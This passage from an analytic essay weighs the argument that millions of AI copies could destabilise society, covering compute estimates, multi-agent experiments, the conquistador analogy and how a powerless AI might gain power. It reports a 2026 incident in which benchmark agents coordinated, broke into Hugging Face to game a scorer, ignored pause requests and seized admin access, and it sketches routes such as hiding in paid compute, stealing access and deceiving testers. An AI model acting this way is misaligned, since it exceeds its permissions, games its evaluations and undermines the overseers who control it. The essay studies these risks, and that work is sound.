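The usable total is 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Each copy needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³, so the data centre can run 2 million copies. These are round figures chosen for illustration, and two of them are especially uncertain:

| Share of chip speed achieved | Copies at 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token | Copies at 2 × 10¹² operations per token |
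|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 40% | 8 million | 800,000 |

The largest number in the table is 200 times the smallest, and the formula leaves out reading, which agents do far more of than writing. In a pilot for the customer-service experiment in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. If reading a token took as much computing as writing one, 2 million copies would shrink to about 34,000. The real reduction should be smaller, because chips can read text in large batches and reuse work on text they have already read. The estimate of 2 million therefore stands for a range from tens of thousands to several million.

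Companies already run populations at the lower end of that range. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). That is about 1.5% of 2 million. We can't infer from this how many Anthropic could run, because the company also needs chips for customers and for training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had been doing less work than the people.

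Running a trained model, which is called inference, is also expensive. When OpenAI ranked its researchers by how much they used agents, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million.

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a copy that wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $43 a day, which is very little for a skilled worker. But 2 million copies would cost $86 million a day, or about $31 billion a year, and a misaligned system could not add that to somebody's bill unnoticed. To run that many copies, it would have to hide inside work that the owner was already paying for, which is one of the routes Karnofsky describes, or first gain control of a lot of money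 or hardware.

### How fast a copy could think

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that machines could also think much faster than people. Their estimate is in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, whereas they take the fastest neurons to fire about a hundred times a second. *The Problem* likewise puts the gap at ten million or more. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural spike (a single firing of a neuron) takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another:

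$$\frac{10^{9} \text{ switches per second}}{10^{2} \text{ spikes per second} \times 10^{3} \text{ switches per spike}} = 10^{4}$$

So a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person, and get through a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this estimate as an illustration of what physics allows, and say explicitly that it is not a prediction about simulating a whole neuron. The thousand operations cover the information that a spike carries, such as changes in its strength along the way, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be surprised if that computation needed well over a thousand sequential steps, but also that scientists have no consensus on the number of transistors involved. The estimate also assumes that the right circuits are wired directly into the hardware. It excludes the time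 that signals spend travelling between chips and memory, where today's machines lose much of their time.

Existing models are far below this limit. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 20 milliseconds over each token, long enough for a transistor to switch 20 million times. Fifty tokens is 35 to 40 words, so the model writes about 15 times as fast as people talk and about a hundred times as fast as somebody drafting prose at 20 words a minute. That advantage is already large, but it is far below a factor of 10,000.

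With a fixed number of chips, running each copy faster means running fewer copies. The data centre in the example can generate 100 million tokens a second in total, which could mean 2 million copies at 50 tokens a second or, if the hardware allowed it, 200,000 copies at 500. Fewer, faster copies would suit a job whose steps have to be done in order, while more copies would suit a job that can be split into parts.

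#### Waiting for everything else

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and experiments take the rest. Thinking 10,000 times faster makes the project about 10 times faster, and thinking faster still can't get it past 10 times. If thinking takes up only half of the time, the limit is twice as fast.

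Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Some delays are much harder to shorten. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the company's examples of things that no intelligence can speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or holding an election before the constitution allows one. Even for AI research, which happens mostly on computers, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that people working five times faster would only double the pace of progress.

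How much this protects society depends on the task. A new drug or weapon needs laboratory work that takes weeks, whoever plans it. Breaking into a computer network is mostly computation and messages, so the attacker has little to wait for. The delays may instead fall on the defenders, who need one person to read the alert and another to approve shutting something down. An attacker 15 times faster than its victims can do a lot before they respond.

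### A million workers on one problem

Adding researchers tends to bring diminishing returns, because two people working on the same problem often try the same idea, and a large group spends much of its time finding out what everyone else is doing. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. The economist Charles Jones included it in a 1995 model of research, which Ord uses in his analysis of AI research. In Jones's model, the output of *L* researchers working at the same time is proportional to *L* raised to a power λ (lambda), where λ is at most 1.

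If λ is one half, output grows as the square root of the number of workers. A million copies then produce 1,000 times as much as one copy, so each contributes a thousandth of what it would produce alone. Doubling the workforce to 2 million raises output by only 41%.

A thousandfold gain sounds enormous, but the comparison is with a single worker, and society does not put a single worker on its important problems. Suppose 10,000 people of equal skill already work in some field. By the same formula they produce 100 times as much as one of them, so the million copies produce only ten times as much as the field does:

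| λ | A million copies compared with one worker | A million copies compared with 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |
| ¾ | about 32,000 times | about 32 times |
| ½ | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| ¼ | about 32 times | about 3 times |

Nobody has measured λ for a million AI workers. The square root is a convenient choice, and the true value surely differs between kinds of work.

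The formula also describes people working on a shared problem. A million copies that each do a separate job barely interfere with each other. One copy can look for weaknesses in one hospital's network while another looks at the next hospital's, and a million copies can talk to a million different people. For work like this, λ is close to 1 until the targets run out. Much ordinary crime can be divided this way, but proving one difficult theorem or planning one coup cannot.

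### Copies make the same mistakes

Asking many people for an answer works well when their errors differ, because the errors partly cancel. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to go wrong in the same places. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how much this costs, using a standard formula from survey statistics. If the answers of *N* agents have a correlation of ρ (rho) with each other, they carry as much information as

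$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With ρ = 0 all of them count. With any fixed ρ above zero, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join. At ρ = 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent opinions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna gave teams of up to 30 copies of a small model three sets of hard questions. The copies answered alone, then debated for two further rounds, in which they saw one another's answers and revised their own. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the correlation between copies was about 0.97 even before they debated, and 30 debating copies produced no more variety of answers than one. On arithmetic word problems, debate reduced variety. Thirty copies that didn't see one another's answers produced about as much variety as six independent agents, but after debating they produced only about as much as 1.8.

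Individual copies did correct more errors than they introduced during these debates. But copies improved about as much when they reread their own earlier answer or saw irrelevant answers to other questions. The benefit seems to have come from answering the question again.

Agents that all answer correctly will agree, so a lack of variety partly reflects easy questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether the agents were right and wrong on the same questions, and the effective number hit a ceiling there too. Most of the models they tested were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The only change they found that raised the ceiling was mixing models from different families. A misaligned AI could do the same, though the other models might not share its aims.

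Shared errors matter much more for judgement than for labour. Agreement among a million copies is weak evidence that they are right, because they tend to make the same mistakes, but they can still search a million different places. Shared weaknesses also help defenders, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many others, and learning to recognise one copy's methods teaches defenders something about the rest.

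### Experiments on teams of agents

A team usually has more computing available than a single agent, so a fair test gives both the same amount. The largest such test is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google and MIT. It compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without checking them. In the second, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

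The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% success | 57% to 81% better |
| Web research | 31.8% success | from 35% worse to 9% better |
| Office tasks | 62.9% success | from 11% worse to 6% better |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% success | 39% to 70% worse |

The changes are relative. In finance, a single agent scored 34.9% and the best team scored 63.1%. The team's agents could examine regulatory filings and other sources in parallel, while a single agent worked through them in turn and ran short of steps. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

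Unchecked teams also spread errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. These figures reflect the extra work visible in the agents' records rather than how often the teams failed. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when it succeeds more often. If this held generally, teams would become less useful as models improved. Yang and Shi point out that the effect behind the threshold is not statistically significant under a stricter correction that Kim and colleagues themselves applied, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb.

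Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shops and telephones. Either one agent handled the whole conversation or three shared the work: a planner that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. The team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many. But the team was seriously handicapped, because the planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the record changes exactly as the planner ordered. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment, so part of the 28-point gap may be due to this team's poor design.

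Making a team bigger also has drawbacks. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as agents join. On logic problems, accuracy with one Llama model fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight. The paper also reports that the number of tokens grows with the square of the team's size, as one would expect if every agent reads what every other agent writes. Eight agents form 28 pairs, but a million form about 500 billion, so a population that size would need managers and departments, as human organisations do, and would lose some detail at every level.

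These experiments test something narrower than premise 3. Most compare one agent with several that share the same amount of computing, whereas an AI that takes over more chips has more computing in total. They also use small teams, while Karnofsky's argument is about millions of agents. The Next Web describes a comparison closer to his case, in which nine Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% of a performance gap on a research problem, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23%. No Claude agent was tested alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result came from using nine agents and how much from using Claude. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that a group of agents can cooperate on an attack, but there is no single-agent attempt to compare it with either.

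On this evidence, copying multiplies a small advantage almost in proportion to the number of copies when the work splits into many separate jobs, but much less when the work is a long plan in which each step depends on the last. An AI slightly better than people at finding software flaws could therefore make good use of a million copies, while one slightly better at strategy would gain much less from them.

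## Whether greater cognitive ability brings power over society

Premise 4 of the destabilisation argument is that capability gives power over society. But a million copies of an enormously capable model could still have no power if all they could do was send reports to people who ignored them. Several critics think the argument fails at this premise.

### Where human power comes from

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that people today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet we can alter the planet's climate and they could not. They conclude that the difference must come from knowledge, tools and technology. On this view, asking how far AI will exceed the human brain makes the wrong comparison.

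Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the fear of AI into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems growing power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have harmless aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent more capable systems from gaining more power. For example, a company could give an AI that orders warehouse stock access only to the ordering system, limit it to actions that someone can reverse, and install a circuit breaker that halts unusually large orders. These measures work whatever the AI's aims are. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many such limits lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its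 own design.

Grace reaches a similar view by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people worked out and passed on, and from banks, phones and other means of coordinating with strangers. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence alone gets a person almost nothing, and that an AI twice as clever as anyone alive would earn a larger share of the same technology everyone else can buy, rather than have technology twice as good.

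She allows an exception in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either, and the first AI that can is only slightly better than the best person but better than all of society at that task. The exception applies wherever the result depends on the best individual rather than the total effort. Some searches for software flaws may be like this, if a flaw is too subtle for any human expert to notice.

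Alice is also a poor model of an AI, because AI companies train their models on a large part of what humanity has written down. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) even define large models as a technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated, and they think it a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing this information and at coordinating, and that her correction may therefore make little difference. An AI would still lack a place in society, with no job, bank account, vote or legal rights unless people provided them.

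### Intelligence against other advantages

Among people, the link between intelligence and power is fairly weak. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and that elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than their voters. Premise 4 depends on something like the claim that whoever is more intelligent today will have a larger share of control tomorrow, even against a rival who starts with more of everything else. Grace knows of no reason to believe this, and she distinguishes it from the claim that whoever has more control today will have a still larger share tomorrow.

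The earnings figures are only a weak test of this. About one person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or more, so such a person competes with many others who are just as bright, and has only one body and one working day. Nobody has observed what happens when such a person can be copied a million times. But the figures count against the idea that a modest advantage in quality brings power by itself.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026). Markets, bureaucracies and democracies all turn situations too complicated for anyone to grasp into something manageable, such as a price, a crime statistic or a vote. Farrell and Shalizi call each of these a "coarse-graining", a summary that keeps some features and discards the rest. A language model is another coarse-graining, made from a huge body of text.

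Farrell and Shalizi use this to argue against the idea that a sufficiently capable AI could replace a bureaucracy and run things almost perfectly. A bureaucracy has to choose between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s the US Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against getting immediate help to the unemployed, and no official could use computation to work out how much of one was worth how much of the other. Statistical models also gain accuracy in common situations by doing worse in rare ones. Subordinates would also learn to mislead the AI. When China's leaders began judging provincial officials by economic statistics, the officials found ways to improve the statistics, and they could just as easily falsify the documents used as input to a model.

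This gives good reason to doubt that an AI in charge of a country would govern it competently, but much weaker reason to doubt that it could wreck the country. Farrell and Shalizi themselves describe an example from Maoist China, where exaggerated harvest figures led the central government to take too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved. The government had enough power to cause the famine but too little information to foresee it. An AI with bad information and real authority might do something similar without being superhuman at anything.

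Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear. That would hinder a misaligned AI trying to steer such a bureaucracy, but also the people trying to supervise it.

### How a system without power could get some

None of these critics shows that an AI would have to remain powerless. People who start with little power sometimes gain a lot by persuading others, making money, stealing access or being trusted with decisions.

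The last of these may need the least effort from the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that requiring a person to approve every action would help much, because the reviewer ends up approving actions without scrutiny or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits and monitoring. They also describe letting AI do whole tasks as an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the resulting mistakes to discourage it. An AI could also gain influence by advising officials, even without formal authority, if everybody consulted it. Farrell and Shalizi mention a US defence undersecretary who wants Pentagon staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to the institutions where power is most dangerous.

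Narayanan and Kapoor's main safeguard against giving AI too much control is that organisations test a system on unimportant work first. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run anything important. Such testing should catch systems that misunderstand instructions, but it would not catch one that behaves well during the trial period and differently afterwards. The safeguard therefore depends on how well organisations can detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it as an engineering problem that AI will also help to solve.

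An AI can get past the other limits more directly by stealing access, as OpenAI's agents showed by breaking into Hugging Face. A thief with an administrator's password can do whatever the administrator can, at least until someone notices. External limits only work if the AI can't break them, so how much power it can get depends partly on how good it is at hacking.

Money is harder for an AI to acquire honestly. Grace points out that an AI's earnings would go to its owner, who would not need to pay it to work. To build up its own funds, the AI would have to divert money or find someone willing to hold money for it.

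As for persuasion, Grace imagines a world in which AI systems have no property or votes and almost everyone is suspicious of them, but people still can't stop them talking. They speak movingly and say they are an oppressed and suffering minority, and there is a constant risk that somebody will choose to give them power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. But a recruiter can often offer people something they want, and a general who is promised the presidency may think a coup is very much in his interest.

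### Pizarro and the Inca Empire

The Spanish conquest of the Americas is the usual historical evidence that a small advantage can topple a large society. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, describes three early sixteenth-century campaigns in which a few hundred or a thousand Europeans beat far larger opponents. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explains that he is arguing against a "simplistic model" of takeovers, whose natural conclusion is that nobody can take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

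Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. They had steel armour, steel swords, horses and a few guns, all new to the Incas. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of guesses he made before reading histories of the period, Kokotajlo ranked armour first in importance and guns last for Cortés's similar conquest of Mexico, with only 20% confidence in the whole ranking. The Spaniards also had experience, as Pizarro's plan closely resembled that of Cortés, who had taken the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace about a dozen years earlier.

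The Inca empire was already in trouble when Pizarro entered it. An epidemic had swept through it and had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro arrived just after one of them, Atahualpa, had won. He said he came in peace, got a meeting with Atahualpa, ambushed his attendants and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. Then he killed Atahualpa, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

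The Spaniards then installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo dates their complete dominance to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. But they had thrown the Inca state into chaos within a few months, and the destabilisation argument requires only that, not the state's replacement.

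#### Disease, allies and luck

Readers objected that Kokotajlo had understated the role of disease, and cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*. Kokotajlo replied that in Mexico, smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after the emperor was dead and Cortés had fled the city. It struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and he still had to fight a huge army to get back in. This reply is fair for Mexico but does not apply to Peru, where the epidemic came first and helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo accepts that disease helped by sowing chaos, and offers the fallback conclusion that a moderate advantage can be enough when the other side is already in disorder.

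His third case did not involve an epidemic. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than he did. Like the other two, he relied on local allies, but he had better ships and more help from home, and he wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires. His small force gained a great deal of influence without a conquest on Pizarro's scale.

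Local allies did much of the fighting everywhere. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his force. It is at least as accurate to say that the Aztecs' neighbours overthrew them with Spanish help, and that the Spaniards then betrayed those neighbours, as to say that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire.

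The written record also favours the Spaniards. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, a case study in a student history journal, notes that the conquerors' letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and made the native population look childlike. Kokotajlo attributes the part of the Spaniards' success that technology can't explain to superior cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which is what the conquerors would have wanted their readers to believe.

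He considers whether he picked unusually lucky conquerors and rejects the idea, since all three came from one small region in one short period and there were few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and four of them made it back to Mexico. A failed expedition like this would not be chosen as an example of an easy takeover.

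#### What the analogy can show

The conquests do show that a small group can take power without starting out stronger than everyone else. They also make it easier to see how an AI might use people. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a struggle between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers.

These wars are much weaker evidence about intelligence. Pizarro's men were no cleverer than the Incas, but they had better equipment, had seen the same tactic work before and arrived at a convenient moment. The case therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from technology and knowledge. Kokotajlo extends the argument to AI by supposing that an advantage in intelligence "perhaps" brings the same benefits as an advantage in experience. That is the claim in dispute, and these wars can't settle it because neither side in any of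 them was more intelligent than the other.

The starting positions also differ. Atahualpa had never met a Spaniard and badly misjudged what Pizarro would dare to do, whereas people have worried about treacherous machines for well over a century. Pizarro's soldiers could carry their own weapons, but an AI could not, and it would depend on people to keep it switched on. However, the AI would know far more about us than Cortés knew about Mexico, and it would not have to cross an ocean to reach potential allies.

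### When a small edge compounds

How much a small advantage matters depends on how often it gets used. Suppose that an AI has a 55% chance of winning each contest against a human rival, and that whoever wins most of *n* contests comes out on top. If *n* is odd and the contests are independent, its chance is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.55^{k}\, 0.45^{\,n-k}$$

which adds up the probabilities of every way to win more than half:

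| Number of contests | Chance of winning most, with a 51% edge | With a 55% edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 11 | 53% | 63% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% |

A side with a 55% chance of winning a single contest has hardly better odds than a coin toss. Over 101 such contests, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of them, because good and bad luck mostly cancel while the edge is there every time.

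Small advantages compound even more dramatically in trading. A trader who stakes a tenth of its funds on each of 1,000 even-money bets, with a 50% chance of winning each, typically ends up with less than 1% of its starting funds, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves it down 1%. With a 55% chance, it typically ends up with about 150 times its starting funds. A small edge can therefore be valuable, though in practice other traders would notice and stop taking the bets, or copy the method, long before the thousandth.

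The AI's chances shrink when it has to win every time, as in the 20-step job described earlier. With a 55% chance of success at each of ten essential stages, a plan works about once in 400 attempts. A coup or a secret escape is more like this than like a series of trades, and one failure may expose the plotter for good. An attacker who needs only one success doesn't need an edge. With a 5% chance per attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once in 101 independent attempts.

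Independence between contests matters in all these cases. If the AI wins by exploiting one weakness, and the other side repairs it after the tenth loss, the table no longer applies to the remaining contests. A small edge is therefore most useful where contests are frequent and the losers don't share what they learned. Phishing, small frauds and online advertising largely fit that description. Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa, by contrast, was a single contest, and if it had gone badly he would probably be as obscure as Narváez.

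### From good answers to results in the world

An AI also has to turn its answers into real-world effects, and the available experiments suggest that much of their value can be lost in the process.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory procedures, some with language models and some with only the internet. The two groups had similarly little experience at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. The models gave no visible advantage in completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of those with AI managed, against 6.6% of those without.

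These percentages are consistent with 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. It used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of autumn 2026, and it tested beginners. An AI with money could hire a trained technician, and the trial didn't measure how much the AI would help that person.

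Novices with access to language models did far better on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their average score on one coding task rose from 0.167 to 0.778, though the models made no clear difference on long-form virology questions. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between their results isn't an exact measure of the difficulty of laboratory work. But the gap is what one would expect if much of the skill is manual and depends on noticing when something has gone wrong.

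A similar loss occurs in software, which involves no physical work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times faster would make releases 1.3 times faster if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. This estimate is crude because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, and 180% is the top of the range.

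The gap may not last, since companies may reorganise their work around AI and agents may take over some of the reviewing. The finding also concerns developers who want customers. They have to make a program that people choose to download, keep it working and answer complaints. An AI that writes code to break into a hospital needs no customers and can skip the review.

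## What AI agents have done against instructions, and whether society could contain worse

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Investigators have since published detailed accounts of what the agents did and wrote. The attack is therefore a good test of two premises of the destabilisation argument: that some systems may pursue unintended aims (premise 2), and that society does not stop them in time (premise 5).

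### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had assigned the agents to ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that test how well an AI can turn software flaws into working attacks, and had given them no work on Hugging Face's site. In each task, the agent must use one specified flaw to break into a practice program, then retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, so it leaves off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access.

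*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents at work. These records include each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Claims about what the agents believed or wanted are based on that text.

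An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's practice programs can't be broken with the specified flaw. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a message in a service that the agents shared for installing software. Other agents found it, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on its servers, and about 700 joined the attack.

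#### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within about four hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

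Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but Wijk and colleagues could also read the chains of thought, which are better evidence of motive. However, the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

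On either account the agents were misaligned, since nobody at OpenAI wanted them to fool the scorer or steal answers. Many also had accurate information about what they were allowed to do. One wrote that its instructions covered the practice program and "not external HF", paused, and then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. A few refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

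OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During one of the training runs for the main model involved, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them. The company also thinks agents trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Premise 2 relies on training going wrong in this way.

The test's design partly explains the agents' behaviour. It included 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The July test is therefore a poor guide to how often such things happen in everyday use. But even after a hundredfold reduction, many copies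 could still produce many failures. If one run in ten went wrong before the change (an invented figure), one in a thousand would go wrong after it, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million runs.

The attack also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that copies would cooperate. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they cooperated even though their tasks differed. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. But they also got in each other's way on Hugging Face's servers, ignored requests to pause and never found a general way past the scorer. Their common aim was tied to a test that would soon be over, so the July attack gives no evidence that copies would share an aim for the months or years that Karnofsky's scenario requires.

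#### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared software service, and OpenAI's security staff begin repairs |
| 8 July | Tests resume on the rebuilt service, and agents set up a new message board |
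| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |

OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first note and eight days after the break-in began. Someone at the company had seen both kinds of forbidden behaviour in May, but the people who handled the July crash did not know how much it mattered. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI finally made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen passwords found in OpenAI's investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

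Hugging Face did much better. The activity on its servers lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system that sorts security alerts spotted the break-in.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is the company's own judgement, made when it already knew the details of the incident.

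#### The damage

The agents obtained some internal datasets and passwords from Hugging Face. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the passwords and reported the attack to the police.

Agents at OpenAI then gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July, though OpenAI says this did not affect its products or customer data. The company quarantined the main model and delayed some of its largest training runs. It also began monitoring the chains of thought of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The attack was a contained incident, the lowest level on the scale of disruption.

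### Other incidents in 2026

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports Anthropic's July disclosure that its models had breached three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, and Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes all four. In each case, a test that should have been sealed off was mistakenly connected to the internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read someone's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

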